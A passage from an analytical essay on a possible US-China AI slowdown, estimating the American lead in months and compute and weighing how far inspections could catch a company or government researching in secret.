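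Amodei welcomed the incident channel but wants to keep export controls on chips. Those controls can help verification by making it harder for China to assemble a large secret cluster, but they also give it a reason to smuggle chips and hide where they are. Hidden chips would undermine a registry, which works only if owners declare what they have.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much more ambitious deal, in which both countries would pause for a couple of years, with elaborate checks against cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and self-interest. The 2026 agreements support that scepticism, since neither government has accepted inspections of its AI companies.

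### How much time the American lead allows

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without a deal. The usual estimate puts the American lead over China at about seven months, based on when models are publicly released. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer. The total of about nine months is still less than Trump claimed.

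If American companies halved their pace while China continued as before, they would lose half a month of their lead every month, so a nine-month lead would last 18 months. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers also slowed down because they had fewer American advances to learn from. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the amount of data others collect from its models by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

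Reducing compute might also shrink the American lead less than expected. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, enough for a lead of around 13 months if China could not copy them. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months to the lead. American companies that gave up half of their compute would lose about three months, or a quarter of the lead. The calculation assumes that past trends continue and that algorithmic progress doesn't suddenly favour China.

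### Hidden research and partial verification

The most serious objection to any verified slowdown is that a company or government could continue its algorithmic research in secret. Satellites and electricity records can help find a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, because it needs a large building and over 100 megawatts of power. But a better training method may be a few pages of code, which a small team could develop on chips officially assigned to other work and then copy to another country in seconds.

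On this view, verification makes matters worse. Honest companies stop while the cheater keeps improving its methods, and inspectors don't see this until the cheater uses those methods in a large run. By then it may be so far ahead that catching it makes little difference. Open research adds to the problem if the agreement limits only training, because the cheater can also use improvements that other companies have published but not used.

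Supporters of partial verification can reply that researchers still have to test their methods, and that the most capable models have needed large runs. Inspectors could therefore miss the research and still catch its most dangerous use. They also don't have to catch every violation. In the earlier example of two companies, keeping the promise was the better choice once the chance of detection passed one in three. Three methods that each had a 15% chance of catching a cheat would together have a 39% chance if they failed independently. The real figure could be lower, because a very well hidden site might escape all three.

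Partial verification is more convincing for a short slowdown than for a long one. Suppose inspectors can find any cluster more than a tenth of the size needed for today's largest training run. If efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, a cluster just small enough to escape them could match that run after about 15 months, and one a hundredth of the size needed could match it after about two and a half years. Inspectors would have to keep getting better at finding small clusters, or the agreement would have to limit research as well. If efficiency only doubled each year, the larger of these clusters would need more than three years to catch up, giving inspectors much longer to find it.
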